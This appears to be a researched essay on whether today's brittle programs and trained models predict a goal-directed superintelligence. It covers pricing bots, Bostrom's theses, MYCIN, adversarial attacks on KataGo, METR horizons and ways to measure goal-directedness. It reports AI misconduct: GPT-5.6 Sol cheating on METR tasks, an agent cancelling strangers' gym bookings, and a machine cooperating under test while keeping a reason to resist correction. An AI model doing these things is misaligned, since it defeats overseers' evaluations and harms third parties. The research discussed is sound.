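# Do today's computers tell us whether a superintelligence would be goal-directed?

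## What is being predicted, and from what

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of intellectual work. The question is how much today's computers reveal about whether such a system would be goal-directed, that is, whether it would tend to select actions because they bring about some outcome. No superintelligence exists, so forecasts have to rely on other evidence, and the computers already in use are the closest available. Many of them are brittle, meaning they fail sharply when conditions differ slightly from those they were built or trained for. Many also follow narrow instructions to the letter, even when the result is senseless. Some writers expect a superintelligence to pursue its goals just as rigidly, with vastly more power. Others consider the rigidity a defect of unintelligent machines and expect it to fade as intelligence grows.

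### An ordinary program

In 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory looked on Amazon for a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers offered new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Eisen followed the prices day by day and worked out the two rules behind them (Eisen 2011, *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*). Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

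Each rule makes commercial sense on its own. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. Eisen guessed that Bordeebook did not own the book and meant to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it needed a margin. Together the rules multiply the price by about 1.268 in every daily round, which doubles it roughly every three days, with no ceiling. The price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93. Profnath then noticed, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), and the next day its copy cost $106.23. Bordeebook's rule then set its price at $134.97.

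Neither program malfunctioned. As Eisen remarks, they had no built-in sanity check. The sellers had goals, but the programs, as far as Eisen could reconstruct them, only performed a multiplication, and nothing in it represented customers or the value of a book about flies.

### Three predictions

Suppose a superintelligence took over the pricing, under an instruction as crude as the old rule. One prediction is that it would pursue the instruction literally and without end, and use its intelligence to keep the seller from interfering. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, imagine a "Golem Genie" that will enforce throughout the universe whatever moral principles a person gives it. If told to maximise pleasure, it would fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasurable experience there is. They expect a superintelligent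 machine to share the genie's two properties, which they call superpower and literalness. In *Ghosts in the Machine*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky considers the objection that a machine able to rewrite its own code would throw off such constraints. He replies that the decision to do so would itself be the effect of a chain of causes that began with the original code.

Others predict that a superintelligence would outgrow this rigidity. It would know, better than any bookseller, that nobody wants the book at that price. They find it odd to suppose that a machine intelligent enough to outwit humanity would act against everything it knows about what its makers meant. They expect it to weigh any single instruction against the rest of its knowledge. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall, whom Muehlhauser and Helm cite but disagree with, makes a moral version of this prediction. He suggests that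 machines may turn out more moral than people, and offers as partial evidence that criminality in humans falls as IQ rises.

A more recent prediction is that a superintelligence would be as inconsistent as today's models. It might set an absurd price one day and a sensible one the next, then switch to reorganising the catalogue. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether very capable systems will fail by steadily pursuing goals nobody intended or by taking actions that further no goal at all. They measured error incoherence, this report's term for the share of a model's error that comes from variation between attempts rather than from a consistent mistake. They expect a future in which AI sometimes causes "industrial accidents" but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

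These forecasts are based on different kinds of machines. Muehlhauser and Helm, like Yudkowsky, wrote about machines whose goals and source code are written by a programmer, while Hägele and colleagues studied systems whose behaviour nobody programmed line by line.

### Written programs and trained networks

In a hand-written program, somebody chose the rule and typed it in. A reader of bordeebook's code could presumably have found the number 1.270589, changed it, and known what the change would do.

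No one can point to such a line in a neural network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than a hundred experts, describes how these networks are trained. Data pass through layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a strength, called its weight. When the network makes a mistake in training, an algorithm written by people adjusts the weights to improve its performance. After many adjustments, the network can detect patterns that nobody specified, using rules that no programmer wrote. In a network for images, for example, early layers may respond to edges and later ones to faces.

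A language model is a network of this kind. In pre-training, the first stage of training, the network receives a passage of text and predicts the next fragment, and training adjusts its weights according to the error. This happens across billions or trillions of examples. The resulting model continues text by assigning a probability to each possible next fragment. Software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step. The same question can therefore produce different answers, which matters a good deal for the prediction of inconsistency.

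Developers then prepare the model for use through post-training. They train it further on examples of the responses they want. They also use reinforcement learning, in which they score the model's outputs and adjust its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may reflect human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code works. Developers have also used reinforcement learning to train models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which can be very long.

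Developers turn such a model into an agent by surrounding it with hand-written code, which Schneier and Raghavan's *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (2026) calls the harness. The harness controls when the model is run and its access to tools such as a browser or a command line. The model produces text requesting an action, and the harness carries out the action and feeds back the result, repeating until the task ends. Schneier and Raghavan recount how the programmer Simon Willison asked an agent to find the cause of a stray scroll bar in a web application. The agent found the bug, but along the way it opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot tool, built a page to reproduce the fault and set up a local web server to collect measurements, none of which he had asked for.

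Agents of this sort can produce results much like the book about flies. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes one that got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. Nobody had written any rule about cancelling reservations, or thought to forbid it. People always leave most of the conditions of a request unspoken. The paper borrows an example from Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores (1987), in which someone who is asked whether there is any water in the refrigerator answers yes, in the cells of the eggplant.

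### Goals as numbers

Much of the theory about superintelligence describes goals in a third way, neither as a written rule of behaviour nor as a product of training. A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number. An agent with such a function considers each available action, multiplies the value of every possible outcome by the probability that the action leads to it, and adds up the products:

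expected utility of an action = Σ (probability of outcome, given the action) × (utility of outcome)

The agent then takes the action with the highest expected value. Suppose a bookselling agent values only revenue. A price of $100 with an even chance of a sale has an expected value of $50, while a price of $1 million with one chance in 100,000 has an expected value of $10. This agent would never have followed bordeebook up to $23 million. But it might commit fraud, because a profitable fraud also scores well unless the agent's utility function penalizes it.

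Muehlhauser and Helm have this design in mind, with utilities assigned to states of the world. They distinguish it from the reinforcement learners of their day, which they thought had only the goal of maximising expected reward and might therefore seize control of the reward signal. A language model doesn't fit either description neatly. Its developers do not write a utility function into it, and Hägele and colleagues stress that it is not an optimiser of anything before reinforcement learning and has to become one through training. A utility function may still describe a model's choices well, but this has to be established by measurement.

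### Bostrom's two theses

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary for the dispute. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses "intelligence" narrowly, for skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and instrumental goals only because they serve a final one.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Nearly any degree of intelligence could, in principle, go with nearly any final goal, because a search for the best plan can serve any goal. His examples are a machine that counts the grains of sand on Boracay, one that calculates the decimals of pi for ever, and one that makes as many paperclips as it can. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to have complicated motives, and a mind that urgently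 wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis depends on the narrow sense of "intelligence". Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he never minds what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. Parfit thinks this man is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still plan flawlessly around his odd preference, and that is all the thesis requires. For the same reason, Bostrom does not think the existence of objective moral truths would refute him. A machine might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty it needs to grasp them.

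The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims help with so many different final goals, in so many situations, that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Bostrom, who builds on earlier papers by Stephen Omohundro, discusses five: survival, the preservation of one's final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. The preservation of goals bears most directly on whether a superintelligence would keep its original goals. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal later, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to it. Bostrom lists circumstances in which other reasons can outweigh this one. An agent might alter its goals to make itself trustworthy to partners, or to suit others who care what its goals are. It might also have a final goal about what sort of agent to be, or part of its utility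 function might take more resources to store than it is worth.

An agent may go to great lengths even when its goal is modest. Bostrom imagines an agent that maximises expected utility and wants only to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly, and another inspection would slightly raise the probability of success. If inspecting has no downside for the agent and no other action would increase expected utility more, it keeps inspecting and acquiring resources for further inspections.

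Neither thesis implies that a superintelligence will have a goal. Orthogonality is a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it would remain true even if every superintelligence people built were benevolent, or if none were an agent. The commentary *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) notes that Bostrom, in his later book, also claims only that a superintelligence "could be" programmed with stable, overwhelming final goals. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of orthogonality that is also about what can exist. Instrumental convergence applies only to agents that already have a final goal, since without one there is nothing for survival or resources to help achieve.

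Bostrom proposes at least three ways to predict what a superintelligence would pursue. One can ask what goal competent designers would give it, what motives a digital copy of a human mind would inherit, or which instrumental aims would serve almost any goal. None of these extrapolates from the behaviour of existing software.

The theses also allow for a superintelligence that is only a tool, which answers when somebody consults it and has no goals between queries. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog post on Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that a crafty AI bent on destroying humanity could do it, but asks whether people should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences.

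### What to prepare for

If a superintelligence would steadfastly pursue a wrong goal, its goal has to be right before it becomes too powerful to correct, because it will have a reason to resist correction. Muehlhauser and Helm discuss a proposal to get the goal right in advance, and devote most of their chapter to why human values are so hard to specify. Good behavior during testing would offer little reassurance. Bostrom points out that a machine whose goal was to calculate the decimals of pi might cooperate with people for as long as this yielded more decimals, and turn on them once it did not.

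An erratic system calls for something closer to accident prevention, such as redundancy, independent checks and limits on irreversible actions. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging a model's answers to the same question reduces the variation in inverse proportion to the number of answers. Averaging does not correct a consistent mistake, and it is of little use to an agent whose actions are irreversible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accordingly treats unreliability and loss of control as separate risks.

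If superintelligent systems pursue goals less rigidly, the dangerous period may come before superintelligence, when systems are powerful enough to do damage but still too rigid to notice it. If a superintelligence were a tool, precautions would focus on the people who use it and the permissions they give it.

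## Brittleness in written programs and in trained models

Forecasts that extrapolate from today's computers usually start from the ways they fail. People call at least four different failures brittle:

- A program executes a flawed instruction literally. Bordeebook's pricing rule did this when it asked $23 million for a book about flies.
- A program fails on an input that its makers did not foresee. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, could do nothing with the name of a bacterium that doctors came to understand only after its completion.
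- A program beats ordinary opponents but loses to one who searches for its weaknesses. Superhuman Go programs lose to a strategy that human amateurs can defeat.
- A program succeeds at a task and then fails at the same task on the next attempt. A customer-service agent might refund the right amount in one run and the wrong amount in another.

Greater intelligence might cure some of these and leave others, so they need separate evidence.

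### Expert systems

An expert system is a program that contains a human specialist's knowledge, usually as hand-written rules. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy called such programs brittle because they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers intended and usually did not detect their own limitations.

His main example was MYCIN, which advised doctors on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It asked about symptoms and test results, accepted only single words or stock phrases in reply, and recommended antibiotics. The whole consultation consisted of applying rules, each of which told the program to carry out an action when a pattern matched something in the database. Used as intended, MYCIN scored about as well as experts in bacterial disease.

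MYCIN's variables covered only bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. If a user entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy remarks that this would presumably kill the bacteria, but that the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then. MYCIN had applied its rules correctly, but it had no rules about keeping the patient alive.

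When a doctor entered the name of a bacterium that wasn't in its records, MYCIN displayed "unrecognized response". This happened with the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, which doctors came to understand only after the program was finished. This failure is safer than the cholera advice because the doctor can see it.

In both cases a programmer had to add what was missing, and the design made this laborious. People can use the fact that colliding objects often make a noise to produce a noise, avoid one or explain one. But McCarthy points out that a rule of MYCIN's type holds a fact only as part of one specific procedure.

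Language models have largely closed this gap. Their training text is full of doctors, hospitals and death, and nobody has to decide in advance which facts matter to a prescription. But a system with wide knowledge and great skill may still have weaknesses that a determined opponent can find, and the best evidence of this comes from Go.

### Go programs and their adversaries

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, chooses its moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. It learned mainly by playing against itself. It generally plays better when it makes more "visits", or steps in that search, before each move.

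In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program to beat KataGo. This adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run any position through KataGo's network to predict the reply, but could not read the network's weights. At first the adversary would have lost every game to the full program, so it trained against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved. Its training took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

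The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Yet it lost to human amateurs. The adversary wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. For most of such a game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without a computer's help.

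KataGo keeps choosing moves that it rates as likely to win, right up to the loss. It misjudges the position but has the same goal as in any other game.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games, 0.08% at first, from positions of this kind. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against a network from May 2023. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later networks with the same defence and tried two other defences. In one, they alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, because KataGo's developer suspected that the old design judged groups of stones too locally. They then trained new adversaries against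 all these programs.

| Defence | Defender's visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, network of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, network of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
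| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little effort, but that an adversary could get round the defence with further training. Most of the attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring, and human players find the variations no harder to handle than the original. One adversary learned an unrelated attack that made KataGo needlessly give away two stones, and it beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits.

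The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so they don't show whether later networks can withstand such attacks. It is also unclear how far the results apply beyond Go. Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is training by self-play, in which a program only meets opponents that reason as it does. On the other hand, Go should be a favourable case for robustness, because the programs far surpass people, an opponent has few legal moves, and the programs already train against an opponent. The tests do favour the attacker in one respect, since the defender cannot learn while the adversary practises against it. Even so, the results show that a system can far exceed every human on average and still make blunders that an amateur would avoid.

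### Unfamiliar games and a change of harness

ARC-AGI-3 tests how AI agents cope with situations that are new to them but not hostile. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover what each move does and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which compares the model's results under two harnesses.

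The standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it keeps. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. Astra's best score with the standard harness was 62.7%, at maximum reasoning effort. With the adapter, it scored 98.6% at the same setting and 99.9% at its best setting. Reasoning effort made a large difference with the standard harness, where scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, but very little with the adapter, where the lowest score was 96.7%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

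Whether this counts as brittleness depends on how minor we consider the change of harness. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move and had to resume from brief notes would also play worse. But the games were the same in both tests, and anyone who saw only the standard score would have badly underestimated what Astra could do. An agent's failure may therefore reveal as much about the code around the model as about the model.

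The harness also matters for judging progress. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Sol's figure came from the standard harness, with which Astra scores 62.7%. This is still a very large improvement on unfamiliar games, though ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

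### Success at 50% and at 80%

An agent can also fail at a task it has just completed, even when nothing has changed. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the nonprofit research group METR, gives two relevant figures. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. Its 80% horizon is the length at which it should succeed four times in five. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

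To find both horizons, METR (2026) fits a curve to each model's results, which one can write as

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. It follows that

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, and METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. The tasks it completes four times in five are therefore about a tenth as long as those it completes half the time, which puts β at only about 0.6. If β were 2, the 80% horizon would be half the 50% horizon.

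Part of this tenfold gap comes from the method. Models occasionally fail at very easy tasks, which flattens the fitted curve. When METR counted every attempt at a task of under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell to 9 hours and its 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours. Task lengths are also uncertain. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. A version of the curve with the same slope, β, for every model did best at predicting results it had not been fitted to. With a correction for errors in task length, it gave a 50% horizon of 7 hours 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 30 minutes, about a fivefold gap.

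Inconsistency explains only part of the gap between a model's horizons. A perfectly consistent model could also have a large gap if it always solved some tasks and never solved others of the same length. METR found that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Only the mixed results show inconsistency, while the other tasks show that the time a human needs for a task is a rough guide to how difficult it is for a model.

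METR reports very similar trends for the two horizons, so models are becoming reliable at longer tasks. According to Blockchain News, a secondary source, the 80% horizon of Anthropic's later Claude Mythos Preview is 3 hours 6 minutes. The gap between the horizons has not closed. Models come to routinely complete tasks they once completed half the time, but their results are still uncertain on longer tasks.

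### Consistency from run to run

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured consistency directly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran each of 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on every task in two collections. The first, GAIA, has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. In the second, τ-bench, an agent deals with simulated airline customers, and the researchers used the 26 tasks that an earlier check had found free of errors. Where they could, they switched off the deliberate randomness in the models' choice of words.

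Their score for outcome consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs, an agent scores 1 if all five succeed, 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three succeed. An agent that fails all five also scores 1, because the score measures consistency separately from ability. It also differs from error incoherence, which concerns only a model's errors.

Outcome consistency was low in all the models, including the newest. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways of solving a problem. Over the 24 months, overall reliability, which also covers robustness and the quality of the agents' confidence estimates, improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

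The researchers also made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed the names and formats of data, and reworded instructions without altering their meaning. Most models coped well with the faults and the changed formats. Rewording still hurt many of them, although the latest models generally did somewhat better. One would expect nearly the reverse from a conventional program, which is more likely to break when somebody renames a field in its database.

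The study covers only two collections of tasks and uses a single harness for each, which is a serious limitation given Astra's results. Its results are also slightly hard to reconcile with METR's finding that the 80% horizon is growing about as fast as the 50% horizon. Both can be true, because a model can become more dependable on tasks of a given length while remaining erratic on tasks at the edge of its ability. But GAIA's tasks did not get harder as the models improved, so one would have expected more consistency there than Rabanser and colleagues found.

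### Which failures have receded

Failure on unfamiliar inputs is the form of brittleness that has declined the most. MYCIN could not accept the name of a new bacterium, whereas Astra can work out the rules of a game it has never seen. Part of the remaining brittleness is sensitivity to wording, which is declining more slowly.

McCarthy's other complaint, that programs do not recognise their own limitations, has also lost some of its force. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. The average confidence of recent models is closer to their actual success rate than it was for earlier models. On GAIA, however, recent models' ratings do not separate successes from failures noticeably better than earlier models' did, and some separate them less well. A user may therefore know that an agent is right about 80% of the time but not know which answers to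 check.

Trained models have far more information than MYCIN had about what people want, but they still sometimes meet the literal terms of a test and miss its purpose. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol on its tasks than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. According to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if these attempts counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. MYCIN's cholera advice came from ignorance, but a model might cheat even with ample information about what the testers wanted, so greater knowledge alone may not remove the problem.

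Progress on the other two failures is much less evident. Superhuman Go programs remained vulnerable to opponents that searched for their weaknesses, and deliberate defences only made those weaknesses harder to exploit. Models have become only slightly more consistent between attempts, despite two years of rapid gains in capability.

### Brittle systems with and without goals

None of these failures shows whether a system has goals. "Brittle" is used here in the narrow sense of failing sharply when conditions change slightly. Systems with goals can be brittle or not, and so can systems without them, as four familiar examples show.

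| | Brittle | Not brittle |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Go program that loses to the ring attack | Thermostat |
| Not goal-directed | Chatbot thrown off by a rephrased question | Calculator |

A system can be robust or brittle whether or not it pursues a goal. A thermostat, which turns the heating on and off to keep a room warm, is goal-directed only in a minimal sense, but it holds the temperature on cold nights and when windows are open, though nobody programmed it for those cases. A Go program chooses moves to improve its chance of winning, but it fails against an unusual arrangement of stones. A calculator correctly adds two numbers that nobody has added before, but it seeks no outcome. A chatbot that answers a question correctly, then wrongly when the user rewords it, is brittle, but its error need not serve any purpose. Some chatbots may also have goals, but showing that would take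 other evidence.

The table's entries would change if "brittle" meant literal execution. A calculator adds a mistyped number as entered, and a thermostat next to a hot lamp keeps the heating off while the rest of the house goes cold. Both would move to the left-hand column, but neither would become more or less goal-directed. Likewise, if greater intelligence removed every kind of brittleness, the resulting system could still belong in either row.

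## What goal-directedness means and how it is measured

Calling a thermostat goal-directed commits us to very little, since nobody expects it to resist when someone changes the setting. People who predict a goal-directed superintelligence usually mean something much stronger. The word covers at least four claims:

- A goal helps us predict what the system does.
- The system applies its abilities to a task that somebody gives it.
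- The system represents a goal internally and uses it to plan.
- The system has a lasting goal that nobody gave it.

Some of these claims can be true of a system when others are false. A navigation app, for example, plans a route to whatever destination the driver enters but has no destination of its own. The worry that a superintelligence would pursue goals its makers never chose depends on the last claim, but most measurements concern the other three.

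### The intentional stance

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. The physical stance means tracing the electrical signals through the machine, which would work in principle but take far too long. The design stance means following the program's instructions and assuming that the machine works as designed, but the best chess programs of the time were already too complex for their own designers to do this. An opponent does better with the intentional stance, which means assuming that the computer has certain goals and information and predicting that it will make the most rational move given them.

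In 1971 Dennett did not claim that the computer really had beliefs and desires. The prediction is the same whatever we call the things we ascribe to it. In *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) he went further, arguing that any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively by ascribing beliefs and desires to it is a believer in the fullest sense.

The intentional stance often gives predictions about people, animals and chess computers that we could not get in any other practical way. An obvious objection is that it works too easily, since it can be applied to a lectern as well. Dennett imagines someone explaining that the lectern in his lecture room stays put because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. The prediction is correct, but the supposed desire adds nothing, because we already knew that the lectern would stay put.

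But this seems to make goals depend on the observer's limitations. Martians who could calculate the path of every particle on Wall Street would not need to ascribe goals to a stockbroker. Dennett replies that they would miss a real pattern. The broker could order 500 shares of General Motors through countless different movements of the fingers and voice, with the same effect on the market. Dennett says we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it works is an objective fact.

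*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* offers a useful test for whether a goal explains something that a mechanism does not. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to different sensory inputs. These behaviours share the goal of getting food, but no single chemical explanation covers exactly those behaviours. A thermostat does badly on this test because one simple mechanism accounts for everything it does.

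Lift controllers differ in whether a goal is the best way to predict them. Suppose a controller keeps the lift moving in one direction while there are calls ahead, then reverses it. That rule predicts the lift's movements better than the goal of keeping waiting times short, because the controller follows the rule even when it makes somebody wait needlessly. Another controller might estimate how long each passenger would wait for each of six lifts and send whichever lift gives the lowest total. Someone who had not read its code would predict it more easily from the goal of keeping waiting times short.

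Dennett also imagines a thermostat becoming more sophisticated. A simple one could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different equipment, so little about it concerns heat in particular. A more sophisticated one might recognise shivering people, work out that Winnipeg is cold in December and buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. It would suit hardly any job except heating. Making a system more sophisticated can thus make the description of its goal more specific, but it does not follow that the system would hold on to that goal more firmly.

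### A score for predictability

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and goes left or right. They compare two predictions of its choice. One assumes that the mouse seeks the cheese with whatever degree of competence fits its behaviour best, and the other assumes that it moves at random:

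score = average log probability of its moves if it seeks the cheese − average log probability if it moves at random

If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the averages are −0.50 and −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random scores zero, and so does any system that cannot affect the outcome in question.

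A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure reflects how unlikely the result is to be an accident, whether the mouse seeks the cheese or avoids it. A thermostat that always switched the right way would presumably get the maximum too. The score therefore shows how well a goal fits a system's behaviour, but not how the system produces that behaviour.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object that behaviour rarely picks out a single goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. They also show that the calculation soon becomes impractical when two mice watch each other, since the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively,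 and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system.

Dennett could accept much of this, since he thought the fit itself was an objective fact. But the first objection matters a lot for forecasting. A mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that wants to stop being hungry behave the same way in the corridor but differently when offered bread. Researchers can narrow down the possible goals by varying the conditions, as experimenters do with animals, but they cannot test a superintelligence in advance under all the conditions it would meet.

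### Effort on a given task

A mouse that misses the cheese one time in five may have a poor sense of smell, or it may not be very interested in cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate ability from effort. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a goal it has been given, and calculate it as

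goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (return at full use of capabilities − random return)

The return is the model's result on the task, such as the height of a tower it builds. Suppose stacking two blocks at random gives a tower of 15 cm on average, and a model could reach 18 cm if it made full use of its abilities. If it reaches 17 cm, it scores (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or 0.67. A second model that is worse at measuring blocks, and could reach only 17 cm at its best, would score 1 for a 17 cm tower.

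To apply the formula, one has to know what a model could do if it tried. Everitt and colleagues used tasks that they could divide into parts, and tested each part separately. The models worked in a simulated world, described in text, with three, four or five blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. There were four tasks:

- **Information gathering.** The model builds the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the readings have a typical error of 10%.
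- **Cognitive effort.** The model knows the heights and divides all the blocks into two towers, so that the shorter one is as tall as possible. It only has to state its answer.
- **Plan and execute.** The model also has to build the two towers. One action in five, on average, turns into a random one, and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes appear in the replies.
- **Combined task.** The model builds the two towers without knowing the heights, so it has to measure the blocks first.

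For the information-gathering task, the researchers also asked each model just to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts, each time adding errors of this size to the true heights and picking the two blocks that appeared tallest. They took the average height of the resulting towers as the return the model would get if it fully used its capabilities. For the other tasks, they similarly tested how well the model could list possible arrangements, compare them, choose the best and build an arrangement it was given.

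The study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using 30 random seeds, or starting set-ups, for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and seemed to fall only slightly short on the two tasks that required measurement.

The most common failure was taking too few measurements. Every model measured blocks less often when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but took no more and built towers that were not the best possible.

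Everitt and colleagues considered other explanations for the shortfall. Models can do worse as a conversation gets longer, so the researchers took the Gemini models through the parts of a task one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they tackled the whole task, so length cannot fully explain the shortfall. The models might also have failed to see how the parts fitted together, but their written reasoning nearly always showed the right approach. The researchers did have to remind them that their first arrangement might not be the best.

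The scores measured how well each model did relative to its abilities, rather than whether it succeeded. GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly, but it did no better than other models when it also had to choose the arrangement, so it scored lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes on the same task but scored very high, because they did about as well as their abilities allowed.

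Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on the information-gathering task when the researchers told it to "really go for it" and worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, it did much worse than its measuring ability would have allowed.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that effort is a fairly stable characteristic of a model. But every task involved blocks, and Everitt and colleagues say it would take hundreds of tasks in dozens of fields to be confident. They also had to leave out reasoning models, which kept making up the environment's replies.

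A model can score low without being aimless. Developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which may be why a model stops measuring early. A high score is not always desirable, since the agent that cancelled other people's gym reservations would presumably have scored well. As Everitt and colleagues point out, it is good to make money, but not by fraud.

These scores describe models from early 2025. Later agents often appear more persistent. One, for example, wrote its own screenshot tool to track down a stray scroll bar. But such anecdotes cannot replace the calculation, because they do not show what else the agent could have done.

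### Looking for goals inside a model

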